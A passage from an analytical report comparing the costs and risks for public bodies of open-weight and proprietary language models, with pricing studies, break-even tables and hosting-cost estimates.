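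The savings are much less likely to carry over to AI. LibreOffice runs on the computers caseworkers already have, and each extra user adds almost nothing to computing costs. A capable language model needs expensive specialised processors, which cost money even when idle. An office that stops paying an AI supplier has to spend part of that money on machines and staff to run them. It may also have to replace the model far more often than an office suite. Schleswig-Holstein could use Office 2016 for nine years, while a language model can look dated after one or two.

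## Whether open-weight models cost less in practice

The case for choosing open-weight models over proprietary ones has four premises: a supplier cannot withdraw a model the buyer has downloaded, several companies can compete to run it, it is good enough for most public work, and it costs less in total. An office that accepts the first premise but rejects the last could still reasonably choose an open-weight model, because it may be willing to pay for control.

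### A downloaded copy keeps working

A developer cannot delete or change copies of a model that other people hold, but it may be able to withdraw the legal right to use them. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper arguing for public investment in AI, that the licence for Meta's Llama models is restrictive and that Meta can revoke it. A public body would still have the file after a revocation, but it could hardly keep using it unlawfully. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable in ordinary use, so an office can largely avoid this problem by checking the licence before it builds anything.

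A developer can also stop releasing weights. Meta made Llama widely available through 2025, then launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights, according to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

Xu and colleagues offer a theory of why developers change how much they publish. In their model, a customer gets better at adapting one developer's model by using it, while anything the developer publishes also makes a rival's model easier to adopt. If the customer learns little, the developer does best by publishing everything, charging a high fee and letting the customer leave later. If the customer learns more, the developer publishes less so that the customer will stay. If the customer learns a great deal, the developer can publish more again, because the customer's experience is enough to keep them. The theory is not backed by data, but it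 is a reason for buyers not to assume that a supplier will stay open.

### Several companies can sell the same model

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied prices on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models through one connection. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5 there, while 16 hosts sold the open-weight DeepSeek-V3. Having several sellers did not produce competition when the developer controlled the model. For example, all five services that offered Claude Sonnet 4 charged the same price. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, though the correlation was weak.

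On 16 August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their old level, the first increase in an open model's list price, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Because the model is open, an office renting it from DeepSeek could look for another host and keep using the same model, though it would still need a contract and a security check. Some hosts run compressed versions, so the office should also check a sample of answers, which is much less work than testing a new model.

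Open weights reduce lock-in most here. They do less to reduce the lock-in that comes from the know-how Xu and colleagues describe, since staff who have learned how one model behaves would still have to learn how another does if they switched.

Competition may be weaker for the largest models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). Independent hosts can be very large, though. Fireworks, for example, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026).

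### What the OpenRouter study measured

Nagle and Yue collected daily data from May to September 2025 on how many tokens each model on OpenRouter processed, which hosts offered it and what they charged. When several hosts sold the same model, Nagle and Yue used the lowest price. They matched the models to test scores from two evaluation sites, Artificial Analysis and LMArena.

Closed models (the study's term for proprietary ones) accounted for about 80% of the tokens used and 96% of the revenue. Weighted by use, they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. Open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance on a test of graduate-level science questions. They took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model on that test in early 2024 and 13 weeks a year later.

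The study gives two different price ratios. In its abstract, closed models cost six times as much as open ones, a figure Eastwood repeats in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, an article from the MIT business school. But the study's prices of $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones differ by a factor of eight. The sixfold figure comes from another average in the study, in which open models cost 15.66% as much as closed ones. The two averages probably cover slightly different periods or combine the weeks differently. Eastwood also mistakenly writes that closed models cost 87% more, rather than that open models cost 87% less.

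Nagle and Yue estimated that customers worldwide could save $24.8 billion a year by switching from closed models to open ones that were cheaper and scored better on tests. They calculated that switching would have saved about 70% of spending on OpenRouter, and applied that rate to an estimated world market of $35.1 billion. Other assumptions about the market and the rate of saving gave estimates between $20 billion and $48 billion.

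There are several reasons not to apply that 70% to a public body's budget:

- OpenRouter handled about 1% of the market or less, and its users had chosen a service designed for switching models.
- The estimate leaves out the cost of switching, as Eastwood notes, and counts a model as better if it scores higher on a test.
- The study excludes chatbots sold by subscription, which many public bodies buy.
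- Customers could have made some of the same savings by moving from an old closed model to a newer and cheaper closed one.

After allowing for price and test scores, Nagle and Yue found that open models got between 63% and 88% less use than closed ones. OpenRouter's customers could change models without a new contract or interface, so those obstacles cannot explain much of the difference. Other reasons might include the need to retest prompts, trust in a familiar brand, worries about security, or qualities that the tests miss, but Nagle and Yue could not tell these apart.

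Closed models no longer dominate OpenRouter. Open models processed 69.1% of its tokens in June 2026, according to the investor Tunguz, and eight of its ten most-used models in August were open-weight. The 2025 usage shares and prices are out of date.

### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

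Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Barry reports a lag of six to seven months on cybersecurity tasks in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, but few benefits offices need a model for those tasks.

A lag of three or four months is short for public purchasing, where awarding an ordinary contract can take two years. When the State Department lost access to Claude, it went back to a model about ten months old. An office that chose the best open model and replaced it every year would often have a better model than an office that bought the best closed one and kept it for two years.

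However, an average can hide a large gap on a particular task. Mozilla reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on a test of professional knowledge work. On the usual scale for such ratings, that lead means graders would prefer Fable's work in about 63 of 100 comparisons. On a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41%.

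### What public defenders need

*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people who had experience of public defence, the American system that provides lawyers for defendants who cannot afford one. Sixteen wanted help with evidence, such as transcribing body-camera recordings, summarising documents and finding specific events in long videos. The paper concludes that the tasks suited to AI "do not require the most advanced LLMs" and recommends open models that an office can run itself.

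That conclusion is a judgement based on interviews, and the researchers did not test any models on the tasks. They cite a study in which models running on local machines classified drug and alcohol problems in child-welfare records almost as accurately as people. That study is better evidence, but it covers only one narrow task.

Evidence review might also be difficult for an open model. One defender described a case with more than 100,000 records, and a model that is poor at finding facts in very long texts could miss an important one. An office can reduce this risk by searching the records first and giving the model a few passages at a time. More than half of the people interviewed found current AI tools unhelpful or unreliable, often for legal research, so a weaker model would be a poor choice for that work.

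Confidentiality was another reason, besides price, for recommending open models. Defenders handle medical records and jail calls, and several wanted a "closed universe" that no outside company could see into. If evidence may not leave the building, they cannot use a model that runs only on a supplier's servers, whatever its price. Some court orders forbid putting the evidence into any AI system, which would rule out a self-hosted model too.

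### The break-even point

An open model saves money when the lower price per token outweighs the extra cost of using it. If *F* is that extra monthly cost and the two prices are per million tokens, the break-even volume in millions of tokens a month is

*V = F / (closed price − open price)*

At the OpenRouter study's prices, open models cost $1.63 less per million tokens than closed ones. An institution that uses 2 billion tokens a month would save about $3,300 a month, and one that uses 200 billion would save $326,000. If an open model costs an extra $40,000 a month for staff and operations, the institution breaks even at about 24.5 billion tokens a month. The dispute over whether closed models cost six or eight times as much barely matters here, because the lower ratio raises the break-even point only to about 25.5 billion.

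The benefits office is well below that. Its thousand caseworkers use about 1.3 billion tokens a month for ordinary questions. With 50 heavy users running agents, the total is about 10.8 billion, and with 100 it is about 20 billion.

More recent prices change the answer a good deal, and not always in favour of open models. Taboga compared the main models when Kimi K3 was released. The last column gives the cost of running each model on the same set of tests, so it reflects how many tokens each model uses to reach an answer.

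| Model | Weights | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the same tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

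Kimi K3 costs 60% as much as GPT-5.6 Sol per input token, but 71% as much to complete the tests, because it produces about twice as many tokens as a typical model. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is much cheaper and somewhat less capable. Grok 4.5, which is closed, completed the tests for less than either open model. Developers have since released successors to several of these models, so the exact figures will go out of date, but open models are no longer necessarily cheaper than closed ones.

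The next table repeats the break-even calculation with the same extra $40,000 a month. It assumes 20 input tokens for every output token, as with the benefits office's heavy users, and the same number of tokens for each model.

| Closed model | Open model | Saving per million tokens | Break-even per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 average | 2025 average | $1.63 | 24.5 billion |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 | $4.65 | 8.6 billion |
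| GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | $2.62 | 15.3 billion |
| GPT-5.6 Sol at 50% off | GLM-5.2 | $1.55 | 25.8 billion |
| Grok 4.5 | GLM-5.2 | $0.65 | 61.8 billion |
| GPT-5.6 Sol at 50% off | Kimi K3 | −$0.48 | Never |

The discounts GSA negotiated make the biggest difference. At half price, GPT-5.6 Sol costs less per token than Kimi K3. A 40% discount on Claude Opus 4.8 brings it to $3 and $15, the same as Kimi K3's list price, and Opus then completes the tests for about $190 less. A US agency that can use these discounts would save money only by choosing a cheaper open model such as GLM-5.2. A British council paying list prices would reach the break-even point much sooner.

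### Renting an open model or running one

The extra $40,000 a month is realistic only for an office that runs the model itself. An office that rents the model from a host mainly pays for a contract, a security review and some testing, because the host looks after the machines. If that costs $5,000 a month, GLM-5.2 costs less than a half-price GPT-5.6 Sol above about 3.2 billion tokens a month. The benefits office would save money once it had about ten heavy users, but not on ordinary questions alone.

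An office that runs its own servers pays the same whether or not anyone is using them. Suppose a server costs $20 an hour to rent, or $14,600 a month, and could process 30 billion tokens a month running nonstop. Caseworkers are at their desks for about a fifth of the hours in a year, so the server can process only about 6 billion tokens a month during office hours. In the table, the cost of the servers includes the $40,000 for staff and operations, and the cost of renting a model includes the $5,000.

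| Monthly cost | 1 billion tokens, office hours | 10 billion tokens, office hours | 30 billion tokens, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol at 50% off | $3,100 | $31,000 | $92,900 |
| GLM-5.2 from a host | $6,500 | $20,400 | $51,300 |
| Open model on the office's servers | $54,600 | $69,200 | $54,600 |

At 1 billion tokens a month, self-hosting costs 18 times as much as the discounted closed model. At 10 billion, the office needs two servers to handle demand during working hours, and both sit idle at night. Self-hosting costs less than the closed model only if the server is busy day and night. Even then, it costs slightly more than renting GLM-5.2 from a host, which can use its spare capacity for other customers.

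These throughput and staff figures are invented, and a real office should measure its own. They favor self-hosting in one respect, because the best open models are too big for a single server. Mozilla found that the strongest model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the strongest that fits on one processor scores 23 points below. Kimi K3, which needs more than one server, scores three points below.

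Staff costs explain most of the result. Klotz cites a rule of thumb that operating and maintaining software accounts for 60% to 80% of its lifetime cost, and free weights don't reduce that expense. Developers' experience is consistent with this. In Mozilla's survey, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Of about 1,400 developers, 27% named computing costs as a problem, 24% maintenance and 23% the difficulty of deployment, while 17% said the models weren't good enough.

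An open-weight model can cost little to run on hardware that an office already owns. Cheong and colleagues note that recent open models such as Google's Gemma 4 can run on ordinary laptops. If a defender's laptop summarises documents overnight, the office pays for little more than electricity and somebody's time to set it up. The costs are then much closer to those of LibreOffice, but only for tasks that a small model can do.

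### Objections to relying on open models

The most serious political objection to open-weight models is that the best ones are Chinese, as were seven of the eight open models in OpenRouter's top ten in August. Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, but individual agencies may still refuse Chinese ones. An agency limited to American models could use Amazon Ergo, which on Raschka's figures would put it about three months further behind, though that may not matter for summarising letters.

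Some of the fear of foreign models is misplaced, because a model that runs locally does not need to contact its developer. Nagle and Yue met organisations that believed foreign agents could intercept their questions even if they ran a foreign model on their own computers. A local copy does, however, keep whatever its developer trained into it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that DeepSeek avoids discussing Tiananmen Square and repeats Chinese government positions. This would be a fault in a school's history tutor but probably would not matter in a tool that sorts housing claims. An office can test for such behaviour but cannot inspect its cause, since none of the 16 prominent open releases that Mozilla reviewed included the full recipe for the training data.

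Concerns about safety and support are harder to dismiss. Tan and colleagues argue that open models are often less safe than closed ones because developers release many of them as research products, without the testing and monitoring that a finished service needs. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that users can also remove a model's guardrails. A public body that hosts its own model must check it for harmful answers and security faults, and has nobody to sue. A closed supplier will usually provide security certificates and a contract, although the Los Angeles school district's contract with AllHere did little to help it.

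An office can buy some of that support from companies that host open models. Nagle compares these companies to Red Hat, which sells help and maintenance for the free Linux operating system. A host can promise to keep the service running and take responsibility for security. Buying this support weakens the objection, but it adds back some of the cost that open weights were supposed to remove.

Open weights also leave offices dependent on whoever owns the computers. Taboga concludes that open models shift profits within the industry without eliminating them, since companies still earn money from computing capacity, distribution and customers' trust. An office that leaves OpenAI for an open model on Microsoft's cloud may still be paying Microsoft. But it is in a better position than before, because it can run the same weights on another cloud. Moving would help little if processor prices rose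 everywhere, but closed models would probably get more expensive then too.

### Who pays for the next model

These savings depend on someone continuing to train open models. In July 2026 Mozilla estimated that open models accounted for about a third of AI use but only 4% of revenue. An office that downloads an open model benefits from it without contributing to the development of the next one.

Tan and colleagues conclude that governments should fund adapting and running models as well as training them, and that public institutions should host the results. Training takes thousands of processors, and turning a trained model into a useful assistant depends on usage records that private companies keep. Even finished weights are useless to most people without computers to run them.

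Public bodies have already trained models this way. The BigScience project trained its BLOOM model on a French public supercomputer, and a Swiss consortium trained a national model and published its weights, data and code. But Tan and colleagues acknowledge that European countries spread their computing time over so many separate language models that no project had enough to build a leading one. A treasury could reasonably doubt that another round of funding would do better.

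Private companies are still releasing model weights. Moonshot was reportedly planning to sell shares at a valuation of about $30 billion soon after it released Kimi K3, and Amazon released Ergo in December. These companies have their own reasons for releasing weights, such as selling computing services, and Meta's change of course shows that those reasons can disappear. Public funding would insure against that, and its value depends on how many public services would be stuck with an ageing model if the releases stopped.

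In Xu and colleagues' theory, a government subsidy for using a developer's model can backfire. The developer may raise its fee by more than the subsidy and publish less, so the customer pays more than before. Paying for shared computers instead gives a single developer less opportunity to do this, because the computers can run anyone's open model.

Sharing also solves much of the staffing problem. Suppose 20 offices like the benefits office, each using 1 billion tokens a month, share one team and four servers. The total is $98,400 a month, or about $4,900 per office, compared with $54,600 for an office that runs its own model. That is less than the $6,200 each would pay for GPT-5.6 Sol at list price, but more than the $3,100 it would pay with the federal discount. On these figures, a government that can already get half off a leading closed model would pay about $1,800 more per office each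 month to be independent of the vendor. France's Albert API is a shared service of this kind.
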